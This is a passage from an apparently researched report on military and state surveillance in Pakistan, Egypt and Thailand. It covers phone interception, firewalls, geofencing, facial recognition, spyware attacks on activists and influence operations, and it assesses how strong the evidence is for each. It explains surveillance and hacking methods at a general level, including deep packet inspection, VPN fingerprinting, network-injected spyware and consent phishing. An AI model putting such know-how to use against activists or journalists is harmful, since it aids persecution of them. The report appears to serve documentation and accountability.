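A 2013 law, the Investigation for Fair Trial Act, allows ISI, the Intelligence Bureau and the police to intercept communications only in terrorism cases and only with a warrant from a High Court judge. The government's reports to Sattar showed that no judge had ever issued one. Sattar barred the phone companies from letting anyone use LIMS to obtain customers' data, and held that the prime minister and cabinet would be responsible for any mass surveillance that came to light.

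The government responded by making the practice legal. On 8 July 2024 it authorised officers chosen by ISI to intercept calls and messages "in the interest of national security", under an older telecoms law that does not require a warrant. Global Voices' *Pakistan's intelligence agencies gain legal cover for surveillance* (2024) notes that the Supreme Court had already ruled such surveillance unconstitutional. But that August the court suspended Sattar's order and halted his case. By July 2025 Qazi could find no further progress in it, although challenges to the July 2024 authorisation were still pending in several High Courts.

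A 1997 Supreme Court ruling concerned allegations that Benazir Bhutto, as prime minister, had ordered the Intelligence Bureau to tap the phones of judges, party leaders and senior military officers. Civilian governments can therefore use phone tapping to watch the army, so it matters that the 2024 authorisation went to ISI, an agency under a serving general. In *Shadows of Control* (2025), Amnesty International's presentation of its findings to internet engineers, van Bergen said that officers of a certain grade in both agencies could now use LIMS without a warrant, but according to Qazi, the authorisation covers only ISI's nominees.

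Phone company insiders told Amnesty, "We cannot refuse requests for information if they come from the military." The military also runs its own phone company, the Special Communications Organization, which has about 1.9 million subscribers and almost no competition in Gilgit-Baltistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir.

### How the firewall works

WMS 2.0 monitors internet traffic entering and crossing Pakistan. According to a leaked document from 8 December 2023, the equipment was at an undersea-cable landing station, two telephone exchanges and an international gateway in Karachi. The document also recorded 650,000 entries on a list of web addresses, presumably sites to block.

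At these points, hardware taps the fibre-optic cables and passes the traffic to servers for deep packet inspection. Internet data travels in small packets, each carrying an address and some content. The servers read the address and any unencrypted content, then compare them with the operator's rules. When a phone opens an HTTPS connection, it normally sends the site's name unencrypted, so the firewall can cut the connection before the page loads.

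A VPN hides the name of the site, but its traffic can often be recognised, for example by how the connection begins or by the size and timing of the packets. Amnesty's presentation lists VPN blocking among the system's capabilities but does not specify whether the Pakistani installation recognises VPN traffic with fixed rules or with AI.

Reuters, citing Amnesty's investigation, reported that WMS 2.0 can block about two million active sessions at a time. A session is one continuing exchange between a device and a server. A phone with several apps open may have dozens, so blocking two million sessions could affect far fewer than two million people.

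The system can monitor people as well as block sites. Its operator can see which phone and SIM card visited a website, then find the owner through NADRA, the national identity-card authority. The system can also read email that passes between badly configured servers and insert spyware into unencrypted web traffic. Amnesty is more cautious about storage, and Dawn quotes it as saying that the product "might be storing" records of calls, unencrypted emails and visits to websites. These capabilities are weaker evidence of actual surveillance than an identified victim would be, particularly for the spyware.

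Blocking itself is easier to prove, and it began before WMS 2.0. *Pakistan blocked social media following arrest of former Prime Minister* (Xynou and Yachmeneva, 2023) uses measurements from OONI, a project that tests for internet censorship, to show that several Pakistani internet providers began blocking Facebook, YouTube and Twitter at about 15:00 UTC on 9 May 2023, the day of Khan's arrest, and Instagram the next morning. The regulator then had an older version of the firewall, first installed in 2018. Engineers had meant it to search the web for keywords and block "immoral" content, but the keyword search never worked well.

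The PTA has said that it stopped using deep packet inspection services in mid-2023. This may be true of the older version, but the leaked document shows that its replacement was in place by December 2023. In 2024, users complained of slow connections as the authorities tested a new firewall.

### What Amnesty's evidence can prove

Amnesty and its partners, who included journalists in four countries and the developers of the Tor privacy browser, spent a year on the investigation. For LIMS, they searched commercial databases of customs and shipping records. These show that between 2014 and 2024, Pakistani phone and internet companies received equipment from the Emirati firm Datafusion with software from the German company Utimaco. Shipping records cannot show who uses the equipment or for what, but the phone companies' statements in court and Amnesty's interviews with insiders provide much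 of that information.

The main evidence for WMS 2.0 is a large leak of internal files from Geedge Networks, the Chinese company that built it. The files are now public, so other researchers can check them. They describe meetings, locations and equipment, and identify the PTA as the operator. The files are strong evidence of the system's existence and location, but because they come from the supplier, they contain less about how the regulator's staff use it each day.

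Amnesty wrote to 29 companies and government bodies with its findings, and the Pakistani government answered none of its letters. Ministers now speak openly about the firewall. On 1 December 2026 the information technology minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, told a Senate committee that the firewall and web management system were protecting the country's digital networks, according to Daily Imroz's *IT minister briefs Senate panel on cyber safeguards and connectivity* (2026). She presented it as a defence against cyber threats, but such equipment can also block news and social media sites.

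### From a crowd to a list of blocked passports

After Khan's arrest on 9 May 2023, crowds attacked 39 military sites in four hours, including the army's headquarters and several ISI offices. Investigators used geofencing to look for the attackers. Phones regularly connect to nearby masts, and phone companies keep records of these connections. Investigators can ask for every number that used the masts around a building during an attack, then look up the owners.

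They can also compare lists of phones recorded in different places. Khan (2023) reported in *May 9*, for the broadcaster ARY News, that 154 numbers had appeared both near Imran Khan's home in Lahore on 8 May and at Jinnah House, the residence of the city's army commander, during the attack the next day. The records also showed 225 callers in contact with six leaders of Imran Khan's party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI). The Standard's *Geo-Fencing Report Implicates Imran Khan, Aides in May 9 Riots* adds that Punjab's police collected more than 400 calls between Imran Khan and other leaders, which they said showed that the party had planned the violence. Call records alone can't prove this, because party leaders would have had many reasons to make calls on the day of Imran Khan's arrest.

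Two years later, Fareedi (2025) reported in the Express Tribune article *Blocking of passports* that the authorities had blocked the passports of thousands of people across Punjab, including people with no known part in the riots, after geofencing placed them near the violence. Dozens of them worked in the area, for the government or private companies, and had used their phones there during the riots. Some learned of the block only at the airport or when they tried to renew a passport, and some missed pilgrimages to Mecca. Dozens petitioned the Lahore High Court, where the passport department told the judges that the interior ministry decided who went on the blacklist.

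*Pakistan's digital crackdown*, an article reposted on several campaigning websites, says that NADRA blocked the identity cards and passports of over 5,500 people. It lists the Express Tribune as a source, but Fareedi's story does not give that figure and mentions only passports. "Thousands" of blocked passports is therefore the safer description.

Blocking someone's identity card would be the harsher punishment, because Pakistanis need the card to open a bank account or buy a SIM card. In December 2023, The Express Tribune's *CNICs of 18 PTI leaders blocked* (2023) reported that the government had blocked the cards of 18 PTI leaders at the request of the police. NADRA denied this, telling ARY News that the legal procedures were not complete and it had not blocked any fugitive's card.

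Journalists who covered the protests faced the same problem as the office workers. In the International Federation of Journalists' *Pakistan journalists face tracking, arrests and harassment amid PTI rallies*, leaders of the Pakistani journalists' union complained that police were arresting reporters because geofencing showed them at the scene. Police cannot tell from a list of phone numbers which people were there to report and which were rioting.

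None of these accounts says that the investigators used LIMS, and the investigators did not need it. The interior ministry already had procedures for phone companies to share call records and live locations with the authorities, and Islamabad's police told Sattar that they had obtained such data for criminal cases without a surveillance warrant. Ordinary software can match two lists of numbers. The army still benefited, because the crowds had attacked its buildings.

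The authorities have since also used the method on Tehreek-e-Labbaik Pakistan (TLP), a hardline Islamist party. After riots involving the TLP in 2025, they combined geofencing with bank records to find its suspected financial supporters, according to Daily Pakistan. Police received the names so they could begin proceedings under anti-terrorism law.

The courts have not settled how far the government may go in blocking passports. In a ruling about deportees and suspected human traffickers, the Lahore High Court struck down parts of the rules the government relied on. The Federal Constitutional Court suspended that ruling in April 2026 (Abbasi 2026, *FCC restores govt powers to block passports*). A 2025 constitutional amendment created this court and also gave the army chief new legal powers.

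### Facial recognition in Karachi and Islamabad

The clearest documented use of AI in Pakistani surveillance is a police camera in Karachi. In October 2025 it flagged a passing motorcyclist, Abdul Azeem, as a wanted man. The control room alerted a nearby patrol, which stopped him, checked his identity card and arrested him. Dawn's *Karachi police make first arrest using facial recognition technology* (2025) reports that he faced six cases, including attempted murder and terrorism charges. Police called the arrest the city's first by facial recognition.

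Karachi's Safe City project had installed just over 1,000 cameras in its first phase by then, more than 900 of them in the south of the city. Only 42 of the southern cameras could recognise faces, according to Arab News' *In a first, police in Pakistan's Karachi arrest suspect using facial recognition* (2025). Others read number plates or only recorded video. The police chose public places such as malls, parks and registration offices for the facial recognition cameras.

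Both reports rely on the same senior officer, Asad Raza, and neither says how many innocent people the cameras flagged. The roadside identity check would catch some mistakes, much as officers at Myanmar's borders compare a traveller with a stored record. But one arrest in a city of nearly 20 million people is too little evidence to judge whether the system works well.

Islamabad's older Safe City network, also controlled by the police, opened in 2016 with nearly 2,000 cameras. As Karachi shows, the police can sometimes match far fewer faces than the number of cameras suggests. Such networks can also harm the people who run them if their data leaks. Sadaf Khan, co-founder of the group Media Matters for Democracy, told Dawn in 2024 that data from Safe City, NADRA and the tax authority had all leaked.

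### Where AI is documented and where it is presumed

| System | Main users | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|
| LIMS | The armed forces and ISI | Plausible for sorting recordings and records, but not documented |
| WMS 2.0 | The PTA | Possible in recognising VPN traffic, but not confirmed |
| Geofencing | Police and the interior ministry | Not needed to compare lists of numbers |
| Safe City cameras | Police | Facial recognition documented by police in Karachi |

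The best-documented use of AI is therefore by the police, while the army's most powerful system appears to work without it. Secrecy may explain part of this difference, since Karachi's police wanted publicity for their arrest and the ISI has no such reason to describe its software.

The US National Security Agency has applied AI to Pakistani phone records through a programme called SKYNET, which searched call and location data from Pakistani phone companies for people who behaved like terrorist couriers. Qazi writes that it identified thousands of alleged extremists whom drones later killed, but the headline of the article she cites says only that the programme "may be" killing thousands of innocent people. SKYNET shows that analysts could run this kind of search on Pakistani records a decade ago. ISI has access to the same sort of data through LIMS, and the software for such analysis is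 now much cheaper and easier to obtain.

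## What surveillance and command systems has Egypt's military-backed state built?

Egypt's government has been moving out of Cairo into a new city in the desert. Plans for the city include more than 6,000 surveillance cameras, and in July 2026 President Sisi opened a huge military command headquarters there. His government has almost certainly targeted an opposition politician with spyware. Suppliers and officials have announced AI for the cameras and the headquarters but have not shown it working. The evidence for phone attacks is much stronger, and the attackers did not need AI. It is often unclear which of Egypt's security services is responsible.

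### Cameras for every street

Sisi launched the New Administrative Capital, about 45 kilometres east of Cairo, in 2015. Planners expect it to cover about 700 square kilometres, roughly the area of Singapore, and to house 6.5 million people. In December 2018 the company in charge of the project gave the American firm Honeywell contracts for $31 million of security equipment, which it expected to be working by early 2020, according to Enterprise's *Honeywell to develop USD 31 mn-worth of security systems* (2018).

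In a 2019 announcement carried by Zawya, a business news site, Honeywell described a control centre that would receive video from more than 6,000 cameras and help coordinate police, other security units and ambulances. Software would monitor crowds and traffic, detect thefts, pick out "suspicious people or objects" and raise alarms automatically.

Programs of this kind usually rely on a model trained to recognise people, cars and bags, which marks them in each frame of video and tracks them between frames. Ordinary rules then trigger alerts, for example when a car stops in a traffic lane or the number of people in a square passes a set limit. This counts as AI, but it does not identify anyone. Matching faces to names takes additional software, and Honeywell did not list that function. Even without it, police could use the same alerts to detect a protest as to manage a crowd after a football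 match.

The city's other systems could help identify the people on camera. Reuters' *From creaking Cairo, Egypt plans high-tech leap with new capital* reported in 2021 that residents would unlock doors and make payments with smart cards and apps, and use public Wi-Fi from lampposts. If a card belongs to a named resident, each use records where that person was and when. An operator could then look up the video from the nearest camera. Police would need access to the card records, and there is no public evidence that they have it. Lighting, electricity meters and billing come under a separate City Operations Centre, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Honeywell, Etisalat Misr and ACUD to deploy technology for Egypt’s smart city*.

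Officials say the cameras will detect crime and make the city safer, and that Egyptian law and international standards will protect the data. Many democratic cities buy similar equipment for the same reasons. In Context's 2023 report *CCTV cameras will watch over Egyptians in new high-tech capital*, a software engineer who had bought a flat in the city said he trusted the government and expected the systems to make life easier. Another future resident said such systems became worrying in countries with "repression problems like Egypt".

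They disagree mostly about who can stop the government from misusing the video. Tony Roberts, who studies surveillance in Africa at Britain's Institute of Development Studies, told Context that Egypt's government largely controls the courts and the media, so its surveillance goes unchecked. In Kenya, by contrast, the high court ordered stronger rules for a digital identity scheme in 2020 and barred the government from using it to collect DNA or location data.

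### What was working by 2026?

Much of the government had moved to the new capital by 2026. Parliament began working there in April 2024, and about 48,000 government employees have relocated, according to *Authoritarian Urbanism*, an article in the student-run journal MIR Online. In July 2026, Shorouk News' *تنفيذ 70% من المرحلة الأولى للعاصمة الإدارية الجديدة* reported that the first phase of the city was 70 percent complete.

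The state of the cameras is harder to check. Context reported that more than 6,000 were already monitoring the first residents in 2023, but Honeywell had announced the same number four years earlier and had published no update since. Reporters may have described a planned network as a finished one. The city may also have newer equipment, as *Egypt Security Sector Report*, by the Egyptian writer and activist el-Hamalawy (2025), mentions surveillance towers there from the Chinese company Huawei.

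Even 6,000 working cameras would average fewer than nine per square kilometre across the finished city, so the promise to monitor every street is more believable for the government district and the first neighbourhoods. Adding more would be cheap relative to the cost of the whole city, which early estimates put at about $58 billion. Honeywell's contracts were worth about 0.05 percent of that.

Nobody outside the project has shown that the automatic alerts in Egypt's new capital work. There is no public case there comparable to one in Karachi, where police named a man they had arrested after a camera recognised his face.

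### The army's 51 percent

The military reportedly owns 51 percent of Administrative Capital for Urban Development (ACUD), the company building the city. MIR Online writes that this majority gives the military significant authority over planning, construction and land sales. The military-controlled company also awarded Honeywell the security contracts, which included the cameras.

Honeywell said in 2019 that government officials would be able to see live feeds in the control centre but did not say which ones. Since the centre is supposed to coordinate the city's police, the Interior Ministry probably has people there. Army officers may also have access to the video, but the shareholding in the company alone does not prove it.

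Amaro Monteiro goes further than this evidence allows when he argues, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Militarisation of New Media in Egypt*, that the military already uses AI to watch and control activists. His examples include the new capital's cameras, key cards and Wi-Fi, and internet-monitoring tools that Egypt bought abroad. None of these has to involve AI, and he does not show that soldiers operate them. He also notes that Sisi has put 21 intercity highways, and a two-kilometre strip on either side of each, under military control. The defence ministry could use that land to monitor travellers, but its right to collect rent there is better established.

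### The Octagon

On 4 July 2026 Sisi opened the State Strategic Command Headquarters in the new capital. Most people call it the Octagon, after its eight octagonal buildings, which represent the branches of the armed forces and surround a central command building. The defence minister, the chief of staff and the heads of the services received him, according to Vetogate's Arabic report *كلمة السيسي الأبرز، تفاصيل حفل اِفتتاح مقر القيادة الاستراتيجية للدولة (صور)* (2026). Sisi wore military uniform, which he has rarely done since becoming president.

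The armed forces planned and built the State Strategic Command Headquarters with Egyptian companies, but its stated purpose extends well beyond the army. The Egyptian Presidency's *Inauguration of State Strategic Command Headquarters, New Capital* lists its first objective as "monitoring performance indicators and national security across all state sectors around the clock". The headquarters is also supposed to direct joint emergency plans for the military, the police and the ministries that run utilities. Planners will use digital simulations there to test long-term security and defence plans.

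Such a centre could help in a flood or a national power failure, when the army, the police and the electricity ministry all need the same information quickly and separate control rooms slow them down. The presidency says that fibre-optic cables and encrypted wireless links connect the Octagon to every state institution, field army and province. The site also has enough power, water and housing of its own to keep working for months.

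The presidency's other stated reasons are more political. It wants the headquarters to counter "fourth- and fifth-generation warfare", terms Egyptian officials often use for propaganda, cyberattacks and unrest they blame on foreign enemies. A government that regards protest as warfare could easily treat monitoring its critics as part of national defence.

Official accounts give little detail about the centre's AI. The presidency says that "advanced AI algorithms" analyse large amounts of incoming data and show the results on giant screens. Egypt's state news agency, MENA, says that AI helps the centre to link state institutions, according to Xinhua's *Egypt's president inaugurates "Octagon" military HQ* (2026). Neither names a program, the data it uses or a decision it has informed. The presidency also calls the site's cybersecurity "impenetrable", which no real network is, so its description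 is better read as publicity than as a technical account.

The Octagon could do most of its stated work with ordinary software. A program can display ministries' figures on power output or hospital beds and flag any that cross a set limit. Planners can simulate a flood or a shortage using only equations, running them repeatedly with different decisions to compare the results. AI would be more useful for summarising thousands of written reports or finding unusual patterns that nobody had set a limit for. Such tools are easy to obtain, so the presidency's claim is plausible, but the presidency has not demonstrated them.

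Even the size of the site is uncertain. The presidency gives it as 22,000 feddans, or about 92 square kilometres. *Egypt’s Counterrevolution Erects a Monument to Its Own Survival*, a New Lines Magazine article on the opening, says it covers more than nine square kilometres. The presidency may have added a zero, because 2,200 feddans would be about 9.2 square kilometres.

### Distance from the crowd

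Critics had long suspected that Sisi was moving the government to protect it from protesters, and at the opening he largely confirmed this. Departing from his prepared speech, he recalled the unrest in which crowds had besieged the cabinet, the Constitutional Court and a television studio complex, and had threatened the defence ministry. "It was imperative for the state to move out of the capital," he said, so that this would not happen again.

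Timothy Kaldas of the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy told New Lines Magazine that the new capital and the Octagon were about "regime security first and foremost". El-Hamalawy argues that the generals learned from President Mubarak's fall in 2011 to fear crowds that could occupy public space and surround state buildings. Sisi's own statements support both views. His official reason for the move, to make the bureaucracy more efficient by getting it out of Cairo's traffic, may also be sincere.

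New Lines Magazine also argues that gathering the army's commands where a foreign enemy could hit them together suggests the Octagon is mainly a defence against unrest at home. This argument is weaker, because many countries put their senior commanders in one place to make them easier to coordinate. The United States does this at the Pentagon, which seems to have inspired the Octagon's name.

The geographer Sarah Moser told MIR Online that the government had built a city that was "almost revolution-proof". She thought that with this kind of technology it could probably have put down the 2011 uprising almost immediately. Her first claim is more plausible than her second, because a half-finished desert city would be hard to fill with protesters, with or without cameras. The 2011 crowds were in plain view in central Cairo. Cameras might have helped police find the organisers sooner, but Mubarak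 fell because the army abandoned him, and cameras would not have determined whether the generals backed him.

### The phone attacks exposed in 2019

In March 2019, Amnesty International's *Egypt* (2019) reported that attackers had been trying to break into the email accounts of dozens of human rights defenders since the start of the year. The attempts peaked around political dates such as 25 January, the anniversary of the 2011 uprising.

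These phishing emails asked people to give an outside app permission to use their account, much as someone might let a calendar app read their email. Anyone who agreed gave the attackers access without revealing a password, which an ordinary phishing email steals through a fake login page.

The security company Check Point then found that the attackers had left one of their servers open, and published its findings in *The Eye on the Nile* (2019). The attackers had also made phone apps. They presented one as a way to make ringtones louder, but it only reported the phone's location. They presented another, IndexY, as a way to identify unknown callers, and it had more than 5,000 downloads from Google's app store. It copied each user's call history, including the time and length of every call, and the attackers could list calls between one country and another.

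The server held a list of 33 targets, most of them well-known opposition and civil society figures. In The New York Times, Bergman and Walsh (2019) reported that police had arrested two of the targets in September 2019, after scattered protests against Sisi: the political scientist Hassan Nafaa and Khaled Dawoud, a former journalist who led a secular party. A third, the surgeon Shady al-Ghazaly Harb, had been in detention since May 2018 for criticizing the government on Twitter.

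These arrests do not show that the hacking worked, because the authorities did not need spyware to find a party leader or to read al-Ghazaly Harb's public posts. They also made mass arrests in the September crackdown, detaining more than 2,300 people, according to The New Arab's *Egypt government linked to major hacking operation against activists, opposition figures*.

Several clues pointed to the Egyptian state. One website's registration details listed "MCIT", apparently the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology. The server used Cairo time, and a spelling mistake in the code suggested that its author spoke Arabic. The attackers' tracking software contained coordinates in Cairo, which Bergman and Walsh matched to the headquarters of the General Intelligence Service.

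Some of these clues are weak. Anyone can type a ministry's name into a registration form, and Check Point Research did not name the building at the coordinates, which the attackers might have chosen because their targets were nearby. It also considered that another government could be using the operation as cover. Still, the Egyptian state is the most likely culprit because few others would target Egyptian activists for years without financial gain. The case against General Intelligence in particular rests mostly on the coordinates.

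### Predator and the presidential hopeful

The evidence is stronger in the case of Ahmed Eltantawy, a former member of parliament who announced in March 2023 that he would run for president. He grew suspicious of his phone and took it to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Citizen Lab's *Predator in the Wires* (2023) reports that someone tried repeatedly between May and September to infect the phone with Predator, commercial spyware sold to governments. Predator can turn a phone into a remote listening device and steal its data. It can read messages on the phone itself, so it avoids the problem that encryption poses for Pakistan's LIMS.

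Some attempts relied on Eltantawy clicking a link in fake WhatsApp security warnings or in messages from a supposed human rights worker who wanted his opinion on Egypt's elections. Others did not require him to click a suspicious link. When he visited certain unencrypted websites over his mobile connection, equipment inside Egypt's phone network redirected his phone to a page that tried to install Predator.

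Pakistan's WMS 2.0 can reportedly do the same, but in Egypt there is a known target. Citizen Lab traced the equipment to a link between two phone companies, Telecom Egypt and Vodafone Egypt. It suspected the equipment was on Vodafone's side, because singling out one customer would require access to the company's subscriber records, but it could not prove this. Citizen Lab attributed the attack to the Egyptian government "with high confidence", since Egypt was a known Predator customer and outsiders were very unlikely to have set up the equipment without the authorities.

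The 2023 attempts probably failed. Eltantawy had put his iPhone in lockdown mode, a setting for people at high risk of attack, according to The Media Line's *Egyptian Opposition Politician Targeted With Spyware After Presidential Bid*. An earlier attack succeeded in September 2021, when Predator infected his phone about two and a half minutes after he read a text message with a link. The authorities also used cruder methods during his campaign, including the reported arrests of 12 family members.

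He remained a target after the election. In April 2026 the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Egyptian, Lebanese Journalists Targeted in Cyber Attacks* described phishing attempts on him and on Mostafa Al-A'sar, an Egyptian journalist in exile. The digital rights groups Access Now and SMEX thought an unknown client had probably hired a hacking group that usually works in South Asia. They suspected a government was behind the attempts but could not confirm it. Hiring hackers costs less than buying commercial spyware and is harder to trace, so future attacks may be more difficult to attribute than the one in 2023.

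### Army, police or General Intelligence?

Citizen Lab did not say which Egyptian agency had used Predator, and the technical evidence was not enough to identify it. General Intelligence, Military Intelligence and the Interior Ministry's National Security Agency all had reason to watch a presidential candidate.

When Egypt hosted the COP27 climate conference in 2022, security experts warned that the official app might be able to read delegates' emails and listen to their conversations. Amaro Monteiro reports that critics accused the communications ministry of invasive surveillance. The warnings were about what the app could do, and they didn't identify anyone whose messages officials had read.

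| Part of the state | Reported role | Not established |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Built the Octagon and own most of ACUD | Access to the new capital's cameras |
| Interior Ministry | Runs the police, whom the city's control centre is supposed to coordinate | Control of that centre, or use of Predator |
| General Intelligence | Linked to the 2019 phone attacks by map coordinates | Responsibility for those attacks, or use of Predator |
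| Communications ministry | Accused of surveillance through the COP27 app | Use of the app to spy, or a part in the 2019 attacks |

The Octagon could weaken these divisions. If it does direct the police and civilian ministries in an emergency, over a network that reaches every state institution, army officers could gain access to records and video that the Interior Ministry now holds. The presidency's account of the headquarters does not specify what each service must share. Intelligence agencies that compete for a president's trust often guard their files from one another, and linking their offices by fibre-optic cable would not by itself make them share.

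## How does Thailand's military watch and influence its critics?

Thailand's army and its domestic security agency, ISOC, have used fake social media accounts to praise the military and attack its critics. Someone, very probably a Thai government agency, also put Pegasus, an Israeli spyware program, on the phones of at least 30 people, most of them linked to the democracy movement. The army denies running operations against citizens, but Thai courts have found evidence that it and ISOC have run them. None of these operations is known to have used AI, and the clearest Thai examples of AI surveillance come from the police.

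### Why ISOC outlasts elected governments

ISOC began in the 1960s to fight communist guerrillas and took on other work after they gave up. The legislature appointed after the 2006 coup passed the Internal Security Act of 2008, which gave ISOC a permanent role. Tattep Ruangprapaikitseree, a former protest leader now in exile, explains in an essay for Prachatai English that the Act allows curfews, limits on gatherings and extra surveillance if the cabinet approves.

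A general runs ISOC day to day as its secretary-general, under the prime minister and the army chief. In December 2025 he ordered military commanders in seven border provinces to watch for suspicious drones, according to The Nation's *ISOC steps up watch for spy and “Kamikaze” drones* (2025). ISOC also runs a free hotline for tips from the public.

An elected parliament could repeal the 2008 Act, but Ruangprapaikitseree argues that governments have preferred to protect their coalitions and avoid a fight with the generals. ISOC has also kept its funding, which came to more than 100 billion baht (almost $3 billion) between 2013 and 2023, according to Human Rights Foundation's *Thailand's Disinformation Operations*. Prayut Chan-o-cha, who led the 2014 coup, was in power for most of that period, so the total is weak evidence of how elected governments treat the agency.

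The cabinet's approval may not be much of a check. Political Prisoners in Thailand's *Monarchy, police and military* (2026) summarises the political scientist Paul Chambers's assessment that the army chief's faction now also holds civilian security posts, including defence minister.

### Pegasus on activists' phones

In November 2021, Apple warned Thai activists and academics that state-backed attackers might have targeted their iPhones. Some asked for help from Citizen Lab, the Canadian research group that later investigated the Predator attacks in Egypt, and from the Thai organisations iLaw and DigitalReach. Citizen Lab's *GeckoSpy* (2022) confirmed that Pegasus had infected the phones of at least 30 people, some of them repeatedly, between October 2020 and November 2021. Large protests during that period demanded a new constitution and reform of the monarchy.

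The victims did not have to click on anything. From February 2021, the attackers sent an iMessage with a PDF file disguised as a GIF image. The iPhone opened the file automatically, and data hidden inside took over the program reading it and downloaded the spyware. Pegasus can then copy photos and call records, switch on the microphone and camera and, like Predator, read encrypted messages on the phone itself.

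Citizen Lab found traces of the spyware in the phones' logs. It gave data from five phones to Amnesty International without revealing its own results, and Amnesty's technicians reached the same conclusion using different tools. The true number of victims is probably higher because, according to iLaw's *Parasite that Smiles*, the investigators could not check Android phones for past infections and some activists had already replaced or reset their iPhones.

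The choice of victims suggests that the attacker knew the movement well. Niraphorn Onnkhaow was a named holder of the bank account that received donations for a student group, though she was not a protest leader. Citizen Lab lists 14 infections of her phone between February and July 2021. Another victim was Puangthong Pawakapan, the political scientist who has traced the legal basis of the army's power.

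NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, says it sells only to governments. Many infections came shortly before protests, and a foreign government would have struggled to learn who held the movement's bank accounts. Thailand's National Human Rights Commission also concluded that a Thai agency was involved, according to Amnesty International's *Thailand* (2024). Ministers denied it, and the digital economy minister said he could guarantee that nobody's information was under attack.

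Citizen Lab could not say whether the army or another agency was responsible. An older clue, an account named "Nsbtest", may point to the police's Narcotics Suppression Bureau. Stronger evidence links the military to another product, Circles. Citizen Lab reported in 2020 that Circles' customers included ISOC and a military intelligence battalion. Circles can intercept calls and text messages and locate a phone without hacking it, but unlike Pegasus, it cannot read encrypted chats.

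### Fake neighbours in the south

In February 2021, Facebook removed 77 accounts, 72 pages, 18 groups and 18 Instagram accounts that it linked to ISOC. Facebook's *February 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) describes fake users who posed as young women or as residents of the southern provinces, where Malay Muslim insurgents have fought the state for decades. They used stock photographs as profile pictures. They praised the army and the monarchy and criticised separatists, but also shared local news about COVID-19 and called for non-violence.

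About 703,000 accounts followed at least one of the pages. Some of the pages were openly military, so the follower count doesn't show how many people were deceived. The network spent only about $350 on advertising.

Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy told Reuters, in an article carried by NDTV, that the company had found "clear links" to ISOC. The finding carries weight because Facebook can see account data that outsiders cannot, but the company did not publish that data. The military denied involvement, according to Reuters' *Thai military denies involvement in network removed by Facebook* (2021). BenarNews' *Thailand Launches Probe after Facebook Removes Accounts Linked to Military* (2021) reported that Prayut, by then prime minister, ordered the defence ministry to investigate. He was also defence minister and chaired ISOC, so he was hardly neutral.

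A court case has since produced a firmer finding against ISOC. Angkhana Neelapaijit and Anchana Heemmina, who document abuses in the south, sued over false claims about them on a website called Pulony. A lower court found the posts defamatory but ruled that the women had not proved ISOC ran the site. The Nation's *Angkhana and Anchana* reports that the court wanted technical evidence such as web traffic data, which the women said was nearly impossible for them to obtain.

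On 11 June 2026 the Court of Appeal held ISOC liable because it had the authority to manage the website. The court awarded 120,000 baht to Angkhana and 90,000 to Anchana, about $6,450 in total, and gave ISOC seven days to remove the posts, according to Manushya Foundation's *#StopDigitalDictatorship! A rare win against state-run disinformation in Thailand!* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Thailand* (2026) reported that both women were facing online death threats by the end of July. Nobody has publicly established who sent them.

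### Big Sister Juk Khlong Sam

In October 2020, Twitter removed 926 accounts that it attributed to the Thai army. They had few followers, and researchers at Stanford found that hardly anyone responded to their posts. An account in the name of an invented businesswoman, "Big Sister Juk Khlong Sam", was far more successful. It had almost 110,000 followers on X by April 2025, most of whom appeared to be real people.

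Citizen Lab's *JUICYJAM* (2025) describes how she published protesters' personal details and urged her followers to report them to the police. One Facebook page under her name gave the location of a bakery owned by a protest leader's sister and encouraged people to leave bad reviews. She identified a protester known as Rev in March 2021, and police arrested him that May. Citizen Lab found several cases in which an arrest followed her identifying someone, but police could have identified public protesters without her help.

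Some of her material almost certainly came from officials. It included video filmed from inside a police unit and Facebook posts that only the victims' friends could see. The posts could have come from a confiscated phone, spyware or an informer.

In March 2025 Chayaphon Satondee, an opposition member of parliament, released documents that he said military and police officers had leaked to him. They included two presentations about "our strategy" from a joint military and police Cyber Team. The presentations contained screenshots of tweets, with the account name cropped out, that Citizen Lab traced to Big Sister. One slide showed her tweets as a response to sympathy for an activist convicted of insulting the queen by wearing traditional dress at a protest.

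Citizen Lab could not verify the documents but considered them highly plausible. It attributed the campaign to the armed forces, the police or both, and thought the police more likely because Big Sister promoted the police and called for arrests. It also argued that the only plausible explanation for the slides was that the Cyber Team ran her account. That claim is slightly too strong, because a propaganda unit might also present a friendly outsider's posts as its own success. Officials very probably supplied her with material, but it is less certain that one of them wrote her posts.

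### What the army admitted in parliament

Prachatai English reports that, according to the leaked papers, the Cyber Team made more than 84,000 "attacks" on dozens of people it considered threats to the monarchy. It is unclear what counted as an attack, and the total may include single hostile comments. In *The Thai government must investigate the ISOC cyber team leaks*, Lewis, who works on Thailand for Amnesty's British section, writes that the team also tried to break into activists' accounts during the 2023 election period by guessing large numbers of passwords. He overstates Citizen Lab's finding when he writes that it had confirmed the documents were authentic.

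Officers from the army, ISOC and other services appeared before a parliamentary committee on 1 May 2025. They all denied running information operations against citizens and said they only did public relations and corrected misunderstandings. The army's spokesman, Major General Winthai Suvaree, also denied that the army had commissioned Big Sister. When an MP asked why her profile picture had appeared on a screen at army headquarters in 2021, he blamed an individual's error.

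One leaked report listed politicians and public figures as security threats. Winthai apologised and said that staff had put public information under the wrong headings, which amounted to accepting that the report was real. He also said the Cyber Team papers dated from 2021, when a general who had since retired commanded the team. This suggests that the team did exist, but the date is hard to reconcile with the weekly reports that Citizen Lab examined, which covered August and October 2024.

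After an earlier debate, by contrast, the army called an MP's documents forgeries and filed a complaint against him, according to *MP's claim irks army* in the Bangkok Post. That defence became harder to maintain in October 2025, when the Central Administrative Court found, according to the Bangkok Post, that the army had an information operations unit and that its orders against political dissenters were real.

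The reported targets included Anutin Charnvirakul, then interior minister, whom ISOC had named in one of its reports. He became prime minister later in 2025, which made him ISOC's nominal head. The army said the ISOC report had portrayed him favourably.

| Operation | Most likely operator | Strength of the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Pegasus infections, 2020–21 | A Thai government agency | Strong for the state, weak for any one agency |
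| Twitter accounts removed in 2020 | Army | Strong, but based on the company's data |
| Facebook network removed in 2021 | ISOC | Strong, but based on the company's data |
| Pulony website | ISOC | Strong, after the 2026 appeal ruling |
| Big Sister Juk Khlong Sam | Police, perhaps with the army | Strong for official help, moderate for official control |
| Cyber Team | Army and police | Fairly strong, from leaked papers and the army's own answers |

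### Faces, phones and DNA in the south

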